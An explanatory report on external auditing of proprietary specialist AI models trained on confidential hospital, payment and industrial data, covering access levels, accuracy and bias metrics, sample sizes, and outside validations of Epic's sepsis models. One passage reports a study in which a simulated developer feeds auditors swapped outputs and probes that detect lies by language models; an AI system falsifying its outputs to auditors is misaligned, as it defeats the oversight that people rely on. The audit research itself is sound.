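# External auditing of specialist AI models built on confidential hospital, bank and industrial data

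## What is a data moat, and why does it hinder an outside auditor?

An external audit of an AI model is a structured check by someone who neither built the model nor depends on its builder. Such audits are hard to arrange for specialist models, which are AI or statistical models that perform one professional task, such as predicting which hospital patients will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or which borrowers will default. Firms build these models from confidential records such as patient files, loan histories, insurance claims, and readings from machines and power grids. There are good reasons to keep these records closed to outsiders, but as a result, a regulator, researcher or customer who wants to know whether a model works, and for whom, must rely mostly on what the builder chooses to publish.

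A model's vendor is the firm that builds and supplies it, and its deployer is the hospital, bank, insurer or plant that uses it. One firm can be both.

A data moat is a lasting competitive advantage that comes from holding data that rivals cannot get. "Moat" is investors' slang for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable business. The data often accumulate as a by-product of serving customers, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out, so a newcomer cannot simply buy an equivalent set.

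### Examples from hospitals, payments and industry

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which hospitals use to keep patient files. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic's store holds more than 325 million patient records and that the company has 41.3% of the inpatient market. Epic has trained some models on data from only a small number of hospitals, so the size of its store does not show how much data went into them. One of these models predicts sepsis, another predicts an unplanned move to intensive care or death on the ward, and a third predicts readmission within 30 days. Epic's customers can use a model as it comes or first adjust it to their own patients. Epic trained Curiosity, a newer family of models that simulates patients' future health, on de-identified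 records of more than 300 million patients (Epic, 2026).

Card networks have data moats of a similar size. Flinter (2026), in *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model*, described a model that Mastercard was training on billions of card transactions, with personal data removed, and planned to extend to hundreds of billions. The company plans to build specialist tools on it, with fraud and cyber defence among the first. Flinter, an engineer at Mastercard, wrote that in the company's own tests the model already beat standard machine-learning methods and was better at recognising rare, expensive and legitimate purchases, such as a wedding ring. Mastercard's competitors work at the same scale. According to *CADENCE* (2026), Visa trained its TREASURE model on six billion card transactions, and PRAGMA, a family of banking models, was trained on 24 billion events in the accounts of 26 million users.

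In industry, several companies can share a data moat. *Siemens and Machine Builders Agree on Data Alliance* (2025) reports that Siemens and several machine tool makers, including Grob, Trumpf and Heller, agreed in September 2025 to pool engineering and machine data. The chief executive of Siemens called such company data a "unique data treasure". At the time of the announcement, the partners were planning models that would write instructions for machine tools and others that would predict when a particular machine would need maintenance.

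A data moat may not last. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, modelled competition between firms that improve their products by learning from customer data. A firm's advantage depends partly on how much accuracy improves with more data. If accuracy stops improving after the first million records, a firm with two hundred million has little advantage over a rival with two million. In a shorter essay, *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright conclude that learning from data does not guarantee a lasting barrier to entry.

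A vendor's belief in its data moat matters more to an auditor than the moat's actual strength, because a firm that thinks its data are its advantage will guard anything that might reveal them, including the model's outputs. That fear has some basis. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract about 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. One of the three, Moonshot AI, has neither confirmed nor denied training on such material. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* infers that proprietary interaction data are worth only as much as it costs to extract them. The case concerns general chatbots, but the vendor of a sepsis model could have the same worry about an auditor who wants to submit a million test patients. OpenMined, which has a stake in the matter because it writes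 software for auditing closed models, says that many systems get no outside check at all, while the few outsiders whom firms do let in often receive more access than is safe for the owner.

### Trade secrets, privacy and contracts

"The data are confidential" can mean three things, and people often run them together.

Trade secrecy protects the vendor's model parameters (the numbers the model learned in training), code, choice of inputs and the make-up of the training data. It can also cover ordinary documentation. For example, Patel and colleagues cite Epic's briefs on its models, which include accuracy figures, and note that only readers with institutional access can open them.

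Privacy protects the people in the records, so neither a vendor nor a hospital could publish patient files, even with no commercial reason to keep them secret. But privacy is no reason to withhold an accuracy figure for 50,000 patients or the vendor's definition of sepsis, since neither exposes anyone. Epic says its Curiosity model contains no identifiable personal information. If that is right, the case for keeping the model itself closed has to rest on trade secrecy.

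Contract terms can also limit an audit, since a licence may forbid a hospital to publish test results or to let a third party query the model. A licence may equally require the vendor to hand over documents. Unlike patient privacy, these terms can be changed by agreement between the hospital and the vendor, and they will soon matter more in US hospitals because a federal disclosure requirement is ending. Since January 2025, federally certified health record software has had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool it offers, including the training data, validation method, measured performance and known limits. California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to a nutrition label. In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that removes the requirement (ONC, *Health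 Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The requirement ends on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC had first proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and ultimately dropped 14, but it kept its plan to end the model card requirement.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the paperwork discouraged investment. Some commenters on the proposal replied that the main readers had always been the hospital's purchasing and safety teams, not the night-shift doctor. For auditing, the reply is the stronger argument, because a card that is useless at the bedside can still be the only record of what a vendor promised. According to Nonalgorithmic, from the end of December a hospital that wants the 31 attributes has to write them into its purchase agreement.

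### Who holds what

An audit may need four things, and they seldom sit in one place.

| What an audit may need | Who usually holds it | What keeps it from an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The vendor, and the sites that supplied the records | Trade secrecy and privacy |
| The model | The vendor; the deployer can run it but usually not open it | Trade secrecy and contract |
| Inputs and outputs in use | The deployer; also the vendor, if it runs the model on its own computers | Privacy and contract |
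| Outcomes that followed | The deployer, sometimes incompletely | Privacy |

The bottom two rows matter most for a first check. A hospital knows which patients the sepsis model flagged and, some days later, which of them had sepsis. A plant knows when the pump broke down. Anyone the deployer allows to compare outputs with outcomes can measure accuracy without seeing the training data. This is called external validation, which means measuring a model's accuracy on people or sites that played no part in building it. Patel and colleagues found 22 published studies that did this for Epic's models despite the company's data moat, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Several models were less accurate in these studies than Epic had reported.

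Checks can go ahead outside hospitals too. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, is running a pilot called WISeR in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, Nonalgorithmic relates, the AI approved 62% of requests, and review by clinicians raised the share to 84%. The reviewers thus overturned 22 of the 38 percentage points that the AI had not approved, well over half. That sum requires no access to the model. It requires the log of decisions, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had to sue for records on the pilot. (The clinicians' verdict is also only a stand-in for what patients needed.)

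Many hospitals have the patient outcomes needed to test a predictive model but don't use them for that. A federal survey, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, Healthcare Dive reports, 82% said they had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, though fewer had done so for all or most of their models. A study in *Health Affairs*, using 2023 data, covered only tests on a hospital's own records. It found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested accuracy that way and 44% had tested for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have done these tests. All these figures are self-reported, and a hospital's check of a tool it bought falls short of an external audit. Still, they suggest that a lack of staff and money prevents many checks before confidentiality becomes an obstacle.

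Payments are harder to audit. Mastercard builds its model, runs it on its own network, and lists fraud and chargeback records (a chargeback is a payment reversed after a dispute) among the data it plans to add. All four rows of the table can then belong to one firm, and an outsider has nobody else to ask for access, except perhaps the banks that issue the cards.

### What an auditor measures

Suppose a sepsis model has scored 1,000 patients, of whom 50 went on to develop sepsis. The counts are invented.

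| Risk the model predicted | Patients | Developed sepsis | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (40%) | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Medium (16%) | 300 | 24 | 276 |
| Low (2%) | 600 | 6 | 594 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags. If the hospital sets alerts only for the high group, the model catches 20 of 50 cases, so its sensitivity is 40%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 20 of 100, or 20%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to include the medium group, sensitivity rises to 88% (44 of 50) and positive predictive value falls to 11% (44 of 400). Because the same model produces both sets of results, a buyer learns very little from one of these numbers unless the vendor also gives the other number and the threshold.

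AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 50 cases with each of the 950 non-cases gives 47,500 pairs. The case scores higher in 31,656 of them, and the two tie in 11,788. Counting each tie as half gives 37,550 out of 47,500, or an AUROC of 0.79.

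Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens, and here it is poor. The model predicted a 40% risk for the high group, but 20% fell ill, and its predictions for the other two groups were also twice the actual rate. Over all 1,000 patients, it forecast 100 cases and 50 occurred. AUROC does not detect this, because doubling every risk leaves the order of the patients unchanged. Poor calibration may not matter to a ward that uses the model only to decide whom to see first, but it would matter a great deal to a bank that sets interest rates from predicted default risk. Most of the studies that Patel and colleagues gathered did not report calibration.

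A model's results also depend on the mix of patients, so one hospital's figures do not carry over to the next, even if nothing is wrong with the model. If sepsis is half as common at the second hospital and the model sorts cases and non-cases exactly as before, sensitivity and AUROC stay the same. But positive predictive value for the high group drops from 20% to about 11%, because the group contains fewer true cases and about as many false alarms.

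An auditor looks for bias, drift and failure. Bias means that a model's errors systematically affect one group more than another. If half of the 50 cases were women, and the high group held 14 of the men with sepsis but only 6 of the women, sensitivity would be 56% for men and 24% for women. The overall figure of 40% would not show that difference. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, that can make a model less accurate. For example, a hospital might adopt a new laboratory test or start to treat a new kind of patient. Failure is the broadest term, and means that a model does its task too badly for the use someone makes of it, whether because it misses cases, raises too many false alarms or returns no score at all.

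### What the moat does block

A deployer's records can show how a model performs at that organisation, but they do not provide a public test set, a common collection of cases on which anyone can run competing models. Without one, each vendor reports results on its own data against its own baseline. *TREASURE* (Yeh and Saini, 2025) reports that Visa's model improves the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over the company's production systems. *TransactionGPT* (2025), also from Visa, likewise uses company datasets and an in-house production model for comparison. Both claims may well be true, but an outsider cannot check them without the transactions and the older systems. Nor does the 111% improvement show that detection is now good, because a score that started low can more than double and still be low.

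The second gap is overlap between the training data and the auditor's test data. A model tends to do better on records it was trained on, so a fair test has to exclude them, but an auditor who doesn't know what the training data contained can't be sure the test does. The risk is modest for a model trained on data from a few hospitals and grows with the size of the moat. Curiosity was trained on Cosmos, a pooled dataset that now covers 2,358 hospitals and 310 million patients, according to Epic's *Cosmos* page. An auditor testing it at one of those hospitals would probably include patients whose earlier records were in the training data. Testing only on events after the training data ends would help a good deal, but the auditor needs to know that date.

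The auditor also cannot see how the vendor defined the outcome. One team may identify sepsis from billing codes, another from laboratory values, and another from the doctor's diagnosis. Even when the outcome is death, the definition needs a time limit. Of the three studies of Epic's End-of-Life Care Index in the review by Patel and colleagues, one counted deaths within six months and two within a year. If a model performs badly against the hospital's definition and the vendor's definition is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the model is weak or was built to predict a slightly different outcome, and the vendor can always claim the latter.

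Of the three problems, only the missing test set is about access to records. A page or two naming the training sites, the dates and the outcome definition would mostly solve the other two without compromising any patient's privacy, and would probably do little harm to the vendor's advantage. Much of that information is among the 31 attributes that US vendors will soon be allowed to omit.

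## What can an auditor find out with each kind of access?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) set out the usual names for kinds of auditor access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They borrowed "black-box" and "white-box" from software testing and added their own class, "outside-the-box".

With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's parameters and internal workings, and retrain the model on new examples to see how it changes. With outside-the-box access, the auditor sees training data, documentation, code or internal test results, and could read all of a vendor's files without running the model. Casper and colleagues also use "grey-box" for a partial view of the internals, such as the probability behind a yes-or-no answer.

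Not everyone uses these terms this way. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, count training data as part of white-box access and classify a hospital that holds a model's logs but not its parameters as having grey-box access. So if a vendor says it gave an auditor "white-box access", it helps to ask whether that included any training data.

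Outsiders seldom get more than black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which applies the scheme to the largest general-purpose models, says that deeper access is very limited and that even black-box access depends on the developer's consent.

### Black-box access

Suppose a hospital uses a model that estimates a patient's probability of sepsis from vital signs and laboratory results. An auditor with black-box access can run past patients' records through it. If the hospital also supplies the outcomes, the auditor can calculate sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration by sex, ward and year. That is enough to find a bias in the results, a fall in accuracy over time, or a ward where the model misses most cases.

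Black-box access does not include the outcomes, however, and the scheme has no class for them. Without them, an auditor can learn that the model gives women lower scores than men, but not whether women at that hospital have less sepsis.

The auditor can also test the model on invented patient records. *Auditing AI* (Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, 2023) compares this to crash-testing a car. One test is to raise the lactate value in a record (lactate is a blood marker that often rises in sepsis) and check that the predicted risk does not fall. Another is to leave out a laboratory result and see whether the model still returns a score.

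To find the cause of drift, an auditor can resubmit the same set of test patients every month. If the scores change, the vendor has changed the model. If the scores stay the same while accuracy on current patients falls, the cause is a change in the patients, their treatment or the way the hospital records them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that vendors can update a model without announcing it, and that nobody can then reproduce an earlier test. An auditor should therefore store the date and version number with every output.

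Black-box access is much less useful for finding causes. If the hospital's system shows only alerts, and a septic patient triggered none, the auditor can't tell whether the model gave a low score or a separate rule suppressed the alert. Auditors can try to explain a score by changing the inputs one at a time and watching the output, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that many such methods misidentify which inputs mattered.

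### White-box access

If the sepsis model is a simple weighted sum, the auditor can read how much each input counts from the weights. In a neural network, no single parameter means much, so the auditor has to calculate each input's effect. The main tool is the gradient, which gives the change in predicted risk for a small change in each input. The auditor can follow the gradient to search for patients whose risk the model would get wrong, rather than relying on a test set to include them.

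To check for bias, the auditor can test whether a patient's race can be recovered from the network's internal values even though race is not an input. Casper and colleagues argue that if nobody can recover a user's politics from a chatbot's internals, that is stronger evidence of equal treatment than a list of test conversations. Successfully recovering such information is weaker evidence of unequal treatment, since a model may carry information that it doesn't use.

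An auditor who had all of the model's parameters but no patient data could not calculate the model's sensitivity. The auditor also could not tell from the parameters that the hospital had changed its laboratory test. When investigating drift, the auditor would mainly use the parameters to see exactly what the vendor changed between two versions.

Auditors can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that lets auditors run any analysis they like while the parameters stay on the vendor's computers. They call this "de facto white-box" access.

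### Outside-the-box access

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial model used to pick patients for extra care. The study had the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital, and data on their later health. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The model was therefore passing over Black patients who were as sick as the White patients it selected.

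Scores and outcomes were enough to find that gap. To explain it, the researchers needed to know that the vendor had trained the model to predict the cost of care, not illness. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so a model that predicts cost well will rank Black patients too low. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that without the training data, objective and method, "we can only guess" at why such gaps arise.

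The explanation also led to a fix. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the vendor confirmed the bias on its own data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which cut the bias by 86% by one measure. The fact that explained the bias, that the model's target was cost, can be disclosed in one sentence without exposing any patient's data.

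In the sepsis example, the vendor's files would give the outcome definition, the training sites and dates, and any weaknesses the vendor's tests had found. The files might also explain drift, for instance if all the training records came from before the hospital changed its laboratory test. They would not show how the model performs on current patients.

### The access needed depends on the claim

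*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) instead divides the material by the stage of building a model. The table applies the paper's comparison to the sepsis model.

| What the auditor sees | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which patients are rare or missing, and how carefully the vendor cleaned the records | How the model behaves, since the same data can produce a fair or an unfair model |
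| Training procedure | What the vendor told the model to predict, and which checks it ran | How the model behaves, since the result also depends on the data and on random starting values |
| Architecture, without parameters | Which inputs the model takes and how its parts connect | How the model behaves, since the parameters decide that |
| Finished model | How it scores any patient the auditor submits | Why the vendor made its choices |

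Only the last row concerns the model that doctors use, so Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should get at least black-box access. This access also reveals relatively little. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable secret of the four. Black-box access still carries some risk for the vendor, because an auditor with unlimited queries could in theory rebuild the model. Cen and colleagues suggest that a cap on queries may be appropriate.

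Whether an auditor needs more than the minimum depends, for Cen and Alur, on the claim under test. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Suppose the hospital requires that sensitivity differ by no more than 5 percentage points between men and women. Write f for the model and g(f) for the amount by which it breaks the rule:

g(f) = |sensitivity for men − sensitivity for women| − 0.05

The model complies if g(f) is zero or less. The auditor must choose whether to presume compliance or non-compliance. If the auditor presumes compliance, the model passes unless the evidence shows that g(f) is above zero, so a vendor does best by handing over as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the vendor has to supply enough evidence to show that g(f) is zero or less.

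New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Its rules require enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not specify which presumption to test. Cen and Alur point out that a significance test can reject a presumption but never confirm it. If a hospital tests a model on 40 septic patients and reports "no significant difference between men and women", that is only weak evidence that the model works equally well for both.

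### Is black-box access enough for a narrow model?

Casper and colleagues drew most of their examples from image and language models, whereas a sepsis or loan model returns a single number that can eventually be compared with a real outcome. There is a reasonable case that outputs and outcomes are enough to audit such a model. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, acknowledges in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that input and output data may be enough to check for unlawful discrimination in results. The argument also serves vendors' interests. Casper and colleagues note that in 2021 Google told EU lawmakers, without offering evidence, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code.

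In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. Each classifier had a known gap between its average predictions for two groups. They then trained a second network, the "probe", to estimate that gap, varying the number of queries, the size of the probe and its access to the classifier's internals. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

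These classifiers had only five inputs each, so they are much simpler than a hospital model. But the same reasoning should apply to sensitivity, which is also an average of outputs, taken over patients who had sepsis. The black-box side therefore has the stronger case on claims about accuracy and bias in results.

Black-box access is worse than internal access for checking whether the outputs are genuine. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. From yes-or-no predictions alone, the probe could not detect the swap, however many queries it had (its AUROC stayed at about 0.50). Seeing the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last internal layer added 0.06, and the first layer another 0.05. Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are sure to match how a system behaves in practice is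 therefore true only if the vendor passes on the model's real answers. A hospital can protect itself more easily by auditing the scores its doctors received at the time than by getting internal access. A vendor would have had to falsify those scores during patient care, before anyone knew the outcomes.

More access does not always improve an audit. Goyal and colleagues also trained probes to detect lies by large language models. With full access and the most data, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds.

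Explaining or fixing a model's fault takes more than access to its outputs, as the cost-of-care model showed. Another example is Upstart, a lending platform whose model approves and prices consumer loans, partly on the basis of borrowers' education. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, concluded from outside that people who had attended minority-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and the civil rights organisation NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) to let in an independent monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax. The contract allowed the firm to review what data Upstart held and then choose the tests.

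Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports three main results:

- The monitor found significant gaps in approval that disadvantaged Black applicants. An auditor could find these from the model's decisions and an estimate of each applicant's race.
- It found no evidence that any single input worked as a close stand-in for race. That test requires knowing what each input contributes to the model.
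- It identified another version of the model that would probably have met Upstart's business needs with smaller gaps.

An auditor could not have obtained the last result by querying the existing model, because finding a better version requires training alternatives and comparing them. That takes training data or a vendor willing to do the work. The result also matters legally, because US lending rules can require a lender to adopt a less discriminatory model that serves its legitimate needs.

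Even with this much access, the monitor could not rule out that the model combined several harmless inputs into a stand-in for race. Relman Colfax reports that Upstart also updated the model before the analysis was complete, so the better version was an alternative to an outdated model. The two sides never agreed on how accurate an alternative has to be before Upstart should adopt it, and no amount of access would settle that question.

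Rare failures are another reason to give auditors deeper access, though the evidence is thinner. Suppose the sepsis model fails on one patient in 10,000 because an unusual drug distorts a laboratory value. An auditor who tests 10,000 random patients has a 37% chance of seeing no such patient, and would need to test about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The auditor could not test every possible invented patient either, because 30 inputs with five levels each allow nearly 10²¹ combinations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes the same objection to black-box tests of general-purpose models. A white-box search is more efficient, but it will produce some medically impossible patients, which a clinician would have to filter out. How much it would help with a small hospital model is uncertain, because Goyal and colleagues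 did not test for rare failures.

The last disputed claim is that the model had not trained on data from the auditor's test patients. Critics of black-box audits are right that an auditor cannot establish this from the model's outputs. An auditor with access to the parameters can estimate whether a particular record was in the training data, but using the vendor's list of training sites and dates is simpler and more reliable.

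### How many patients does a bias audit need?

Even where outputs and outcomes are enough in principle, a hospital may not have enough patients. Suppose the sepsis model catches 60% of true cases in one group and 50% in another. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting that gap (the test's "power") and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of true cases needed in each group is roughly

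n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5] ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk in a two-sided test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Only patients who had sepsis count towards the 385, so if sepsis occurs in 3.3% of patient encounters, the auditor needs about 11,700 encounters per group.

A large hospital might collect that many in a year when the groups compared are men and women. For a group that makes up 5% of patients, an auditor would need about 234,000 encounters in total, which a hospital with 30,000 a year would take nearly eight years to collect. The vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. Extra cases in the larger group help only up to a point, because the auditor still needs nearly 200 true cases, or about 6,000 encounters, from the smaller group (here the one with 50% sensitivity).

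The number of cases needed depends even more on the size of the gap. In the invented hospital of the previous section, the model caught 56% of men with sepsis and 24% of women, and detecting a gap that wide takes only about 33 cases per group. Detecting a gap of 5 percentage points, between 55% and 50%, takes more than 1,500 per group. An auditor with data from a single hospital can therefore detect a large bias but easily miss a moderate one.

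White-box access does not reduce these numbers, because every case counted is a real patient who developed sepsis. An auditor can use somewhat fewer cases by testing as the data arrive. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), the auditor submits queries one after another and stops once the evidence supports a decision. The method can use a model's confidence scores as well as its yes-or-no decisions, but the scores are only a stand-in for the decisions that affect people. For small groups, the auditor will usually have to combine results from several hospitals, which can be done without moving the records.

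## What have outsiders found when they tested proprietary hospital models?

Outside researchers have tested Epic's sepsis model on well over a million patient encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits), without using any of the company's training data. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care. The first of its two versions did much worse in hospitals than Epic had reported, but the second has done about as well as reported.

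### Version 1

Epic released version 1 in 2018. It computes a weighted sum of inputs from the patient's record, using weights that Epic fitted to data from three healthcare organisations it did not name. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

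In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published a test of a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's own medical centre. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time.

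Different definitions of sepsis probably account for much of the gap between Epic's results and the University of Michigan's. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and counted only scores from before onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Dutta and colleagues cite another outside study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and measured an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

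Accuracy also varied between hospitals. A 2023 study covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital from the study's authors and list AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest came from hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two highest from those where 4% or 5% did. A high sepsis rate does not in itself lower the AUROC. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* offers a likelier reason. The model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, and sepsis may be hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick people.

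### Was the model ahead of the doctors?

An early warning is useful only if it comes before the doctor suspects sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each patient, they took the model's highest score up to a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

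| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so a score could rise because a doctor had already acted. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some inputs encode, "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

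The drop may also have occurred because an earlier cut-off leaves any model with less information. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the drop in Epic's model may therefore come from the task getting harder. The cause makes little difference on the ward, because the Epic model's scores were no better than guessing before doctors acted.

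The researchers could do this because they had the hospital's own files, which held every score and the time of every order. An auditor given only each patient's highest score and final diagnosis would have calculated 0.87 and passed the model.

Epic replied that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and published on its benefits for patients, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Dutta and colleagues, however, found only one study that showed a possible improvement in outcomes with Epic's model. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alert. But the study selected patients by billing code, and doctors who are more alert to sepsis may also diagnose more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no more of them survived.

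A model that falls short of its vendor's figures can still be useful. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested a children's model in two emergency departments and found it less accurate than the vendor had reported. After the departments introduced it, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though the antibiotic result was borderline. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, which could be chance. When the model raised an alert, a nurse saw it and the team then met to discuss the child, so the meetings may have contributed as much as the model to any improvement.

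### Epic's other models

The 22 studies that Patel and colleagues gathered cover seven Epic models. Epic published no AUROC for the model that predicts admission from the emergency department, so the comparison below covers the other six.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | AUROC in outside studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
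| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death in the coming months or year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that three models (sepsis, readmission and end-of-life) performed below Epic's reported ranges. Epic gave no range for missed appointments, so they could not make the same comparison for that model, although its gap is larger than the one for readmission.

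The readmission result is weak evidence against Epic. At three hospitals in the Duke system, the model scored 0.72 to 0.76, about what Epic had claimed. The average is lower partly because it includes unusual groups, such as 467 people receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital, for whom the model scored 0.51. The end-of-life model's shortfall is harder to attribute to unusual groups. Two of the three studies covered only cancer patients, but in the third, which covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over, the model still scored 0.82, well below 0.89.

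The sepsis average comes from three studies: the two from Michigan and the one at nine hospitals. Singh is an author of all three, which shows how few people were doing this work but is no reason to doubt the numbers. Patel and colleagues also warn that hospitals may be less likely to publish poor results, which would make the averages too high. The opposite bias seems just as possible to me, since hospitals have little incentive to publish a result that merely confirms a vendor's figure.

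Epic responded, as reported in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the review mostly covers first-generation models and that hospitals can adjust some of the current ones to their own patients. That is true, but by Epic's own count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still ran version 1 of its sepsis model.

### Version 2

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of adding up weighted inputs. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. A hospital can retrain ("tune") the model on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it.

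Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 of a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). At each health system, they set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
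|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

These results broadly match the vendor's figures. Epic staff had told the researchers in a video meeting that the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three test sites. Michigan's result was just below that range, Oregon's was within it and the other two were above it. Dutta and colleagues give Epic's positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity as 14% to 20%, which is also similar to what the four systems measured. Two likely reasons for the better match are that Epic and the testers now used the same definition of sepsis and that each system had tuned the model to its own patients.

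Version 2 is also an improvement on version 1. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and version 2 scored higher at every site, where version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2's score of 0.82 at Michigan is not directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, because the newer test used a different definition and included people who went home from the emergency department.

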